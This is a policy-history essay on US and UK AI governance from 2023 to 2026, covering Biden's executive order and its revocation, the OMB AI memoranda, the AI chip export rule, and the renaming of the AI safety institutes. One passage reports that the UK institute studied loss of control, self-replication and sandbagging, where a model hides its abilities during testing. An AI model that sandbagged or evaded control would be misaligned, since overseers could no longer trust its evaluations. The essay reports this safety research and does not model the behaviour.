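At 180 days, the White House again claimed that every requirement had been completed, this time 69 of them. Stanford HAI's *Tracking the U.S. AI Executive Order* found public evidence that 49 were complete and 11 were in progress, but the evidence for the other nine was inconclusive. Including work finished early, agencies had completed 54 of the 150 requirements and begun another 25. Some unconfirmed requirements may also have been completed, because Stanford HAI did not accept White House fact sheets as proof and some of the work was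 confidential.

Auditors with access to agency documents reached a more favourable result. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 requirements it examined. But GAO had picked requirements on management and hiring that were due by March 2024 and had clear deliverables, such as convening a council, so the result provides little evidence about safety testing.

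Stanford's researchers last updated their assessments in June 2024, so the account of the order's last months comes mostly from the administration itself. Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024) reports the White House's claim that agencies had completed more than 100 actions on schedule by the first anniversary. Completion was certainly much better than under Trump's earlier orders. By October 2024, 86 percent of the larger agencies had submitted a compliance plan under M-24-10 or declared that they used no covered AI. But 65 percent of agencies had requested no specific funding for AI, and 89 percent of the publicly named chief AI officers also held another post.

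The number of completed actions also conceals how few had become binding on anyone outside government.

| Measure | Legal basis | Who had to comply | Position on 20 January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company commitments | None | No one | Promises still standing |
| Developer survey | Defense Production Act | Developers that received it | Carried out in 2024 |
| Quarterly developer reports | Defense Production Act | Companies above the thresholds | Proposed rule only |
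| Cloud companies' reports on foreign customers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act | US cloud companies | Proposed rule only |
| NIST guidance | Executive order and NIST's existing powers | No one | Published |
| M-24-10 and M-24-18 | Executive order and AI statutes | Federal agencies | In force |

No final regulation required a developer to test a frontier model or show the government the results. The survey had been compulsory, but officials had conducted it only once and could choose whether to send another.

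### Why Biden did not wait for Congress

Congress was unlikely to pass an AI safety statute in 2023. Control of Congress was split, and the House spent most of October without a Speaker, electing one five days before Biden signed his executive order on AI. The Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, held closed forums on AI that autumn, but the plan he and three colleagues published in May 2024 left committees to draft the laws. Congress passed no general AI safety statute before Biden left office.

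Congress came closer to establishing the US institute in law. A bipartisan bill to do so, the Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act, cleared the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2024. In September the House science committee approved its own version, which dropped "safety" from the name and called the body the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. In October more than 60 companies, universities and advocacy groups, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asked Congress to codify the institute by the end of the year. Neither bill reached a vote of the full chamber, and both expired when the Congress ended on 3 January 2025.

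Neither would have made testing compulsory, so companies could still have refused the institute access to their models.

Biden justified acting alone by the need for speed. The order's opening section said that the "rapid speed at which AI capabilities are advancing" compelled the United States to lead. The record partly supports him. The developer survey went out 88 days after he signed the order, when Congress had not moved a comparable requirement out of committee. But the bureau then took until day 317 to propose regular reports, even though the order had largely dictated their contents. If it had begun in the winter after the signing, it might have finished the rule by summer, early enough to put it beyond the reach of the Congressional Review Act.

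The Biden administration had public warning that the order might be repealed. Trump said at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 that he would cancel it on his first day in office. The Republican platform of July 2024 also promised to repeal it, on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas on the technology, and supported AI development based on free speech and human flourishing instead.

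Supporters hoped that finished work would be hard to discard. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Obama administration official, told Axios shortly before the election that it would make no sense for the winner to throw out the agencies' specifications "and start from scratch". Axios added that agencies would have implemented most of the order before the next administration arrived. The argument was reasonable for guidance, reports and technical standards, which a successor can keep using without endorsing the president who ordered them. It did not apply to the reports from developers, which were valuable only if they continued. With no final rule in place, a new commerce secretary could end them by not sending another survey.

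## January to May 2025: the US order is rescinded

Trump cancelled Biden's AI order with one line in a list of revoked orders. It is item (ggg) in the White House text, between an order ending federal vaccine requirements and one imposing sanctions over the West Bank. His opening justification for the whole list covered diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but did not mention AI.

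Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Its operative clauses started a review but revoked nothing themselves, although Trump introduced it as an order that "revokes certain existing AI policies and directives". His advisers on science, AI and national security had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that conflicted with or hindered the new policy. Agency heads then had to "suspend, revise, or rescind" those actions, as far as the law allowed. If they could not do so immediately, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules permitted in the meantime. Trump also gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) 60 days to revise Biden's two memoranda on government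 AI, and asked for an AI action plan within 180 days.

This review overlapped with the one Trump had ordered on his first day, which covered all 78 revoked measures. He did not require either set of reviewers to publish their findings. Outsiders can judge the results only by what agencies later dropped, changed or continued.

### What the revocation left standing

The revocation did not undo what agencies had already done under the order. M-24-10, the main memorandum on agencies' use of AI, stayed in force because Biden's budget director, Shalanda Young, had cited two statutes as well as the order when she issued it. Her successor, Russell Vought, replaced it on 3 April 2025, 73 days after the revocation and ten days after Trump's deadline.

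During those weeks agencies had to follow *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young 2024), a memorandum that the president had already ordered OMB to rewrite. Its definitions of "equity" and "algorithmic discrimination" refer to a 2023 order on racial equity, which Trump revoked in the same list. Young had made the memorandum's requirements severable, so that if a court blocked one the others would stand, but a new director could still replace them all at once.

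Revoking an order can also affect matters outside its subject. Biden's AI order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over cyberattacks. In March 2025 Trump wrote to the Speaker of the House to confirm that the emergency remained in effect.

Developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department ended with the revocation because it depended on Biden's instruction to the commerce secretary. The Defense Production Act did not change, so a later president could order the reports again without asking Congress. The administration could abandon the proposed rule on quarterly reports by not finalizing it.

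NIST's voluntary guidance remained available but lost some official encouragement. Young had encouraged agencies to draw on NIST's risk management framework, international standards, and the Biden White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. In the corresponding passage, Vought encouraged agencies to develop their own practices and named none of these documents.

The post of chief AI officer survived the order's rescission. At least 57 agencies had appointed one by July 2024, according to Brookings, and Vought gave every agency 60 days to keep or appoint one. He lowered the minimum civil service grade for the post at smaller agencies from GS-15 to GS-14 and removed the officers' duty to promote equity and inclusion. The officers' council also continued, but it will expire after five years unless the OMB director extends it.

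Public inventories of AI uses, which a statute and Trump's 2020 order both supported, also survived. Young had required agencies to mark the uses that affected people's rights or safety, and to report the risks and how they were managing them. She had also required yearly totals for uses that agencies did not have to list individually, such as those in the Defense Department. Vought kept the yearly public inventory but left its contents to later instructions, and he did not repeat her requirement for totals.

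| Product of Biden's order | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' reports to the Commerce Department | Ended | They depended on an instruction that Trump revoked |
| Proposed rule on quarterly reports | Ended unfinished | It had never become binding |
| NIST guidance | Kept | It was voluntary and already published |
| Chief AI officers | Kept | The new administration wanted them |
| Public inventories of AI uses | Kept, with fewer details specified | A statute and Trump's 2020 order required them |
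| Risk practices for government AI | Rewritten | A statute required a memorandum but left most of its contents open |

Legal form explains only part of this pattern. Biden's order and Young's memorandum created the chief AI officer posts, so the new administration could have abolished them as easily as the developers' reports. It kept them because it wanted agencies to adopt AI faster and needed someone in each agency to take charge of that. Nothing it kept placed a binding duty on companies developing AI models.

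### The budget office memoranda, clause by clause

The duties in the new memoranda differ considerably from those in the old ones, though the headings are similar. The headings support Brookings's finding that the continuity was "more striking than the change" and the trade publication MeriTalk's description of the old and new memoranda as "largely pursuing the same goals". Young set fifteen minimum practices, nine for all covered systems and six more for those affecting people's rights. Vought set seven. He merged some duties, moving independent review into the impact assessment, and dropped several others.

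| Subject | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI | A single category, "high-impact" AI |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 365 days after issue, in April 2026 |
| Testing | Real-world testing must show benefits and sufficient control of risks | Testing before deployment, with plans for reducing risks |
| Decision to use a system | Agencies should not use it unless benefits meaningfully outweigh risks | A named official signs to accept the risk |
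| Later checks | Human review at least once a year | Periodic human review "where feasible" |
| Discrimination | Test for significant disparities between demographic groups and reduce harmful ones | Plan for and monitor unlawful discrimination, with no set test for disparities |
| Notice | Tell people when AI leads to a decision against them | No equivalent |
| Appeals | Human review and possible remedy, where practicable | Human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
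| Opting out | A human alternative, where practicable | No equivalent outside pilot projects |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Offer a way to submit feedback, where appropriate |

Dropping the duty to notify people also weakens the right to appeal. Someone who loses a benefit can still ask for a human review, but the memorandum no longer requires the agency to explain that AI was involved. Other laws may still require an explanation in some programmes.

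Vought also exempted pilot projects from the minimum practices. The chief AI officer must certify each pilot, and people should be able to opt in or out when possible. Vought defined a pilot as a programme of "limited scale and duration" but did not say how many people it could affect or how long it could run. Young had exempted agencies' evaluations of possible purchases and their controlled tests, but not tests in real-world conditions.

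Both memoranda list uses that agencies must presume to be risky. Brookings noted that the new list omits election infrastructure and the copying of a person's likeness without consent. The new memorandum also makes it easier to remove a system from the category. Young's rules allowed only the chief AI officer to do this, after a documented risk assessment, and required the decision to be reported to OMB within 30 days. Vought's rules allow another official to do it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. The chief AI officer can overrule the decision, but OMB receives the details only if it asks.

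At least one change did not weaken the safeguards: requiring an official to sign for the risk lets investigators identify who signed if something goes wrong. Vought also kept Young's test for waivers almost word for word. Young had already allowed waivers and required agencies to publish summaries of them, although Brookings presented the public disclosure of waivers as new and the National Law Review listed waivers among the key differences. Both memoranda require agencies to publish a compliance plan every two years until 2036, under the AI in Government Act.

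The later deadline may matter as much as the contents. Young's deadline had passed 50 days before Trump took office, and by then any agency without an extension or waiver should have met the standards or stopped using the system. Vought set a new deadline, which gave an agency that had missed the first one another sixteen months.

M-25-22, the new memorandum on buying AI, also kept most of its predecessor's principles, according to Brookings. It applies to purchases advertised after 1 October 2025. It urges agencies to buy American AI and bars vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. In M-24-10, Young had only asked agencies to consider such a condition. But an OMB memorandum binds agencies, not their suppliers, so these terms affect a vendor only once they are in procurement regulations or contracts.

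Young had also encouraged agencies buying generative AI, particularly the most capable models, to require safeguards and the results of red-team tests. The procurement section of M-25-21 omits this advice. The advice was only a recommendation, but government contracts were one of the few ways the Biden programme could influence developers directly.

### A security memorandum, an infrastructure order and an export rule

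In October 2024 Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. His 2023 order had called for it because OMB's memoranda do not cover AI in national security systems. Revoking the order did not revoke the memorandum, but on his first day Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend by 6 March 2025 which to rescind. It is unclear from the public record what the adviser recommended for the AI memorandum. A president can cancel a national security memorandum alone and without announcing it, so the lack of a published rescission is only weak evidence that agencies still follow this one.

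Biden's order on AI infrastructure, signed on 14 January 2025, had the same legal form as his 2023 order but survived Trump's first day. A likely reason is that it aimed to build the infrastructure the United States needed to compete economically in AI, and Trump shared that aim. Lack of time does not explain its survival, because the list of orders he rescinded that day includes one that Biden signed two days later. Trump did revoke the infrastructure order on 23 July 2025, according to the notes to the federal code in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

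The export rule on AI chips had a firmer legal basis than either. The Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. It created a global licensing system for advanced chips, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and added controls on the weights of some advanced AI models. Companies had until 15 May to comply. The chipmaker Nvidia and others opposed the rule, Nextgov reported in *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

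Two days before that deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced "a rescission" in a press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (BIS 2025). The department told its enforcement staff not to apply the rule. But a press release cannot repeal a published rule, and the law firm Akin wrote more carefully in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (Akin 2025) that the department had "initiated" a rescission.

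The department did not complete the rescission over the following year. On 26 February 2026, BIS sent the White House a final rule that, according to its regulatory agenda, would rescind portions of the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to the blog Chemical Facility Security News in *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Congress could also have cancelled the AI Diffusion Rule under the Congressional Review Act but had not done so.

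Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the press release counted as a rule. GAO decided on 12 May 2026, in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (GAO 2026), that it did. According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet a final action it could review, because the department had not taken the steps needed to carry it out. But the instruction not to enforce suspended licensing and reporting requirements for every company, so GAO concluded that the department should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect.

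The AI Diffusion Rule was therefore still legally in force in May 2026, a year after the department abandoned it. Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking their transactions against it, because the government has five years to bring a case and the rule might still apply to past sales. GAO's decision allowed Congress to cancel the press release, subject to Trump's veto, but did not restart enforcement.

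Earlier restrictions on chip sales to China, Russia and some Middle Eastern countries remained after the department abandoned the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*. On the day of the announcement, the department also issued guidance that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world would violate US export controls. The administration still wanted to keep advanced computing from China, but it objected to extending licensing requirements to most other countries.

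### Company promises after the revocation

The companies' July 2023 commitments had no legal force, so Trump had nothing to revoke. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive test of whether companies kept them. It turns the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers or has a programme to detect insider threats, and looks for evidence in the public documents of all 16 companies that had signed.

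The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest with 13 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Some companies may protect their weights well but keep the details secret for security, and others mostly do not develop their own models.

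The researchers stopped collecting evidence on 31 December 2024, 20 days before the revocation, so their results cannot show whether companies kept to the commitments once government pressure had gone. Finding that out would require scoring the same companies again on their conduct in 2025.

The scores cast doubt on whether White House pressure had ensured full compliance before then. The administration that had obtained the promises was still in office, yet the average company could show publicly that it had kept only about half of them. Wang and colleagues blame a design flaw, the lack of any White House system for monitoring the companies or reporting their progress to the public. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and early signatories tended to score better. These were also some of the largest developers, so the pattern may reflect their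 resources as much as their membership or their commitment.

### The reasons for revocation, and how much changed

In Executive Order 14179, Trump justified the change mainly by arguing that existing policies were barriers to American innovation and that AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He went further in a December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calling his predecessor's policy an "attempt to paralyze this industry". Officials defended the new OMB memoranda on narrower grounds. Greg Barbaccia, of the federal chief information officer's office, said that agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025).

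The order gave the government no power to block a model's release, and the proposed reporting rule would have affected at most 15 companies. Those limits are hard to reconcile with the charge of paralysis. Before the election, supporters such as Brad Carson had warned against discarding the agencies' technical work. Companies could reasonably fear that a later administration would turn reporting into licensing, but that would have been an objection to a future rule.

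Barbaccia's complaint about bureaucracy has more support. Young had required fifteen practices of agencies whose chief AI officers mostly had other jobs as well, and most agencies had requested no specific funding for AI. The objection to "engineered social agendas" also matches Vought's changes, which dropped the tests for demographic disparities and the duty to consult underserved communities. Neither complaint is a reason for the government to stop collecting safety test results from the largest developers.

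Some evidence suggests that the revocation was largely symbolic. There was no final regulation of AI developers for Trump to end, and the companies' promises formally stood. Within the government, the officers, boards, inventories and impact assessments continued. Brookings argued that agencies' investments in staff and oversight would therefore keep their value from one administration to the next.

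That argument is convincing for the administrative structure, but less so for the people government AI affects. People who are refused a benefit by an agency lost the memorandum's promise of notice and a human alternative. The size of that loss depends on how many agencies had honoured those promises by the deadline, which a compliance plan published online does not show.

The order's requirement for frontier models had been modest, but rescinding it had a practical effect. After January 2025, no standing instruction required the Commerce Department to ask developers about training runs or dangerous capabilities. Officials' knowledge of an unreleased model depended mainly on what its developer agreed to show them.

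## February to June 2025: the British and American institutes are renamed

OpenAI and Anthropic had already agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Trump left the institute, a small body within the Commerce Department, in place when he revoked Biden's order. Britain also had an AI Safety Institute and a new government, as Labour had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. The British government removed "Safety" from its institute's name in February 2025, and the US government did the same in June.

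### Founding, money and legal basis

Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, announced the British institute on 26 October 2023. A week later his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023) that the institute would turn the government's existing research team, the Frontier AI Taskforce, into a more permanent body.

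The taskforce had started with £100 million. In the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), ministers promised to continue the institute's 2024–25 funding every year until the end of the decade, provided it could show it still needed the money. They also promised it priority use of public supercomputers, including the new Isambard-AI in Bristol. By early 2024 the institute had about two dozen researchers, according to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*.

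The British institute was part of the department and was not created by statute, so ministers could set it up, and later rename it, without a vote in Parliament. Ministers also gave it no power over companies. It would not regulate them, certify any model as safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. Leading developers had pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their models, and the government could only ask them to do the same for the institute.

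The Commerce Department announced the American institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order. Congress then provided $10 million to set it up, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024 and negotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) reports that the institute had about 30 employees in Washington and San Francisco by January 2025.

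Officials at first presented the American institute as a product of Biden's order. The department headed its announcement *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), and NIST (2023) called the institute part of its response to the order. Legally, however, the institute did not depend on the order. Robusto, in *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next*, explains that the department created it within NIST under long-standing powers. NIST's basic authority comes from 15 U.S.C. 272, which the Future of Life Institute's *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* lists first among the agency's powers. The order gave the institute much of its work, but NIST could employ people to test software without it.

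Trump's revocation therefore took away the institute's main assignment but did not close the institute, though the commerce secretary could still have closed it with an internal decision. Robusto expected "intense scrutiny" of the institute now that the order no longer justified its work. He also predicted that it would at least get a new name focused on innovation and American leadership.

Robusto worked for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that had helped lead a campaign for a permanent institute, so he was not a neutral observer. But the campaign's supporters also included OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Palantir. An administration that wanted to help American technology companies had some reason to keep a body those companies valued.

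### Britain renames first

Peter Kyle, Labour's technology secretary, announced the AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It would gain a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and work more closely with the defence ministry's scientists. Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change".

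Labour had been in office for seven months by February 2025, so the British change of government does not explain the timing of the renaming well. Ministers had left the institute largely unchanged. In November 2024 its director, Oliver Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, wrote in *Our First Year* that the government planned to give it a statutory footing, which they considered a critical step towards the power and independence it needed.

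Most of the changes since November had happened abroad. Trump had taken office in January, and days before Kyle's speech Britain and the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the AI Action Summit in Paris. This suggests that Labour was responding at least partly to the American change of government, though Kyle gave only domestic reasons. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the Commons science committee that the name matched what the public expected of such a body, and his department argued that public confidence would speed the adoption of AI.

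Parliament had not passed the promised statute by the end of 2025. When an MP asked in July whether the institute would receive statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered in *AI Security Institute* (2025) that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use.

### The American institute, February to June

Kelly left the American institute in early February, leaving its direction under Trump uncertain, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The institute's staff were not invited to the Paris summit, where Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) then reported that the administration was including the institute in its mass dismissal of probationary employees, recent hires with weaker job protection. Most of the institute's staff were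 still on probation because the institute was so new.

A government can thus remove a young agency's staff without changing its mandate. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, concluded that the institute was "effectively done for". This was wrong, although it is unclear how many people the institute lost. The new commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had already signalled support at his confirmation hearing, where he was "full of praise" for NIST's work on AI, according to Fortune (2025).

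NIST began to reorient the institute's work three months before Lutnick renamed it. In March it issued new agreements for outside researchers working with the institute. According to a Wired report described in B&T's *Trump wants America First AI in a bid to remove AI safety*, NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. Earlier agreements had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth. The new ones asked them to reduce "ideological bias" and no longer mentioned tools for identifying misinformation.

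On 3 June Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) that governments had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". In the next sentence he promised that commercial AI would stay "secure to our national security standards". The next day, Carvao (2025) found this somewhat contradictory. He concluded that the administration remained committed to AI standards but had shifted its emphasis from safety to "secure innovation".

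### The missions before and after

| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias | Bias, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, safety as a stated aim |
| Added | Fraud, child sexual abuse images | Rival countries' models, international competition, resistance to foreign regulation |
| Kept | Cyber, biological and chemical risks, loss of human control, voluntary access to models | Security risks (now specified as cyber, biological and chemical), voluntary agreements with developers |

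Judging by the documents, the British institute changed less than its new name suggests. The department's 2023 paper defined "AI security" narrowly, as protecting AI systems from attack or theft, and "AI safety" broadly, as preventing harm from AI. An institute limited to that kind of security would have stopped studying whether a model could help someone make a weapon. But Kyle used "security" to mean threats to the country and its citizens, which covers most of what the 2023 paper called safety.

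The British institute's official mission statement hardly changed in 2025. In November 2024 Ilott and Leung wrote that the mission was to equip governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". After the renaming, the UK AI Security Institute said it was to equip them with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The wording had changed more earlier, when the institute dropped its original mission of minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

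One of the British institute's four original priorities for evaluation was loss of control, the possibility that people could no longer effectively constrain an AI system. This is the risk that critics would most expect a security agency to neglect, because it can arise without a criminal or a hostile state. Kyle kept it, writing to the Commons committee ten days after the announcement that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. In October 2025 another minister, Baroness Lloyd, still listed autonomous systems among the institute's subjects when she answered a parliamentary question, *AI Security Institute* (2025).

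Dropping bias from the institute's work was a real loss. The 2023 paper had put biased outputs and systemic discrimination under another of the four priorities, societal impacts. Kyle said other parts of his department were handling these subjects, for instance through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing bias and discrimination. That work is useful, but it is different from testing the newest models for bias with the institute's access and staff.

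The American list of June 2025 covers a narrower range of risks, though it is broader in almost every other respect. Lutnick told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Loss of control is not on the list, and the word "demonstrable" makes it harder to justify studying a danger that no model has yet shown. The list mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in adversaries' AI systems, though CAISI was also told to look for vulnerabilities in American ones.

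The institute's role abroad changed most. In 2023 the department had wanted it to align its work with similar institutes in allied countries, starting with Britain's. In 2025 Lutnick wanted it to resist foreign regulation of American technology and to help ensure American "dominance" of international AI standards. Resisting regulation conflicts with the institute's testing, since an alarming result could support the case for regulation.

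### What the institutes did afterwards

The British institute kept up its rate of testing. It had evaluated 16 models by its first anniversary in November 2024 and more than 30 by December 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). That is at least 15 more in thirteen months, about the same rate as in the first year. The comparison is rough because the second period includes three months before the renaming, but a sharp fall in testing would still be visible.

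In their first year the British researchers tested models for cyberattacks, chemical and biological misuse, autonomous action, weak safeguards and effects on society. In 2025 they studied loss of control by adding a benchmark for early signs that a model can copy itself and experimenting with ways to detect sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities during a test. They also published a study of AI persuasion in the journal Science with more than 76,000 participants. Persuasion had been on the 2023 list of societal impacts, so the institute dropped only part of its work on that subject.

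The UK AI Security Institute also began to publish more of its overall findings. Ilott and Leung had explained that many results were too sensitive to release. In December 2025 the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* contained the first public analysis of its two years of tests, including an estimate that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. The researchers found early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

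The research grants fit the same pattern. Soon after the renaming, the institute opened a £5 million fund for outside researchers. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said in SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* that the money could support work on human oversight of autonomous systems. By February 2026 a separate programme, the Alignment Project, was funding 60 projects on making AI systems behave as intended, according to the UK AI Security Institute. Its £27 million came partly from partner organisations.

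The British institute grew as well, from about two dozen researchers in early 2024 to more than 100 technical staff after the renaming, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The two categories may not match exactly, but the difference is too large for definitions to explain. Hogarth and Leung stayed, but Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, replaced Ilott as director in 2025. His appointment fits the turn towards national security, but the institute continued its research on autonomy and alignment under him.

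OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all worked with the institute in its first year, and they continued to cooperate in 2025. Tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of weaknesses in their protections against biological misuse. Google DeepMind agreed to a research partnership that included shared data and work on monitoring a model's written reasoning. The government was also signing broader agreements with AI companies to promote growth and better public services. Beaumont reports that those with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere all included commitments to work with the institute. Ministers had thus tied safety testing to an economic programme they cared about more.

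Most of this evidence comes from the institute or its parent department, and both had a strong incentive to present the year as a success. Still, the model counts, published papers and named partnerships are specific enough for outsiders to check.

CAISI received $10 million in the first appropriations after the renaming, according to a letter from House members published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). Congress had given the institute the same amount at its founding, when it had fewer tasks. In January 2026 Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). By July 2026 a loan from a federal technology fund had brought CAISI's funding for the year to about $15 million, but the British institute still had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's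 *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Two people familiar with CAISI told Transformer that it had continued to test frontier models and do research throughout, as it had under Biden. The sources are anonymous and gave no number of tests to compare with earlier years. Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI, still had the title of head of AI safety at CAISI in July 2026.

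### The network of institutes

On 21 November 2024, the two countries had also founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco with eight other members, including Canada, Japan, Kenya and the European Commission. In the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), the members agreed to cooperate on research, testing, shared guidance and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development.

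In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed their network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. All ten remained members, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", and it describes a method but not its purpose.

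The United States remained active in the group, even though Lutnick's list of tasks had left out cooperation with allied institutes. Early in 2026 NIST published the members' agreed practices and open questions on automated testing in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*.

### Did the new names protect the work or empty it?

Supporters of the institutes argued that a new name let a new government adopt work it might otherwise have ended. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie presented the American change as a continuation of the core mission and credited support from both parties, industry and the public. Hogarth made the stronger claim that the British institute had focused on security "from the start". That is only partly right, because the department's founding paper put both safety and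 security in scope and made societal impacts a priority.

Critics thought the names showed a narrower purpose. Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, saw the British announcement as a significant change in the government's approach. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said the government appeared to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'". The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) went further, treating the partnership with defence scientists as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of frontier AI. Kyle described that partnership as a way to assess the risks of advanced models, which neither supports nor rules out AI Now's fear.

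In Britain, the critics were right about bias, but the broader prediction that safety work would disappear had not come true by the end of 2025. Testing continued, the staff grew, and the institute did more research on loss of control. The institute would probably have survived without the new name, since Labour had already kept it for seven months under the old one and had planned to strengthen it in law.

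The case that renaming saved the American institute is stronger, because its survival was in doubt. In February 2025 the administration was reportedly preparing to dismiss much of the institute's staff, and a year later the president's science adviser was asking for more money for it. Between those dates Lutnick gave it tasks that the administration valued, such as assessing Chinese models and acting as industry's main contact in government. But industry support and Lutnick's regard for NIST could also have saved it, and there is no way to separate their effects from that of the name.

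There is also more evidence that the American institute's mission changed. NIST dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its research partners before the institute was renamed. By March 2026, the five focus areas that NIST (2026) listed for CAISI were further from the original purpose: spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing for cyber or biological dangers could fall under secure deployment, but it was no longer listed separately.

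## March 2025 to June 2026: the president gains control of independent agencies

The British and American testing institutes were parts of ordinary departments, so the ministers in charge could change their names and tasks at will. Congress had made this much harder at independent federal agencies, whose leaders the president appoints but may dismiss only for causes stated in the agency's founding statute, such as neglect of duty. The binding instructions in Biden's AI order did not apply to these agencies. Trump put them under White House review and dismissed many of their leaders. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that he could dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law against AI companies.

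### Terms, party balance and removal protection

Congress created the FTC in 1914, and the commission now enforces about 80 statutes. It has five seats with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three commissioners may belong to the same party. Under its founding statute, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

The five seats had staggered seven-year terms, which spread appointments over several presidencies. A president who waited for terms to end would fill just under three seats in four years. The party limit reserved at least two seats for people outside the largest party, who could vote against the majority and publish their reasons. Removal protection stopped the president from undoing both arrangements by dismissing members at will. In her dissent in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Justice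 Sonia Sotomayor quotes the congressional record of 1914 to show that the aim was "a continuous policy" that would not change with the president.

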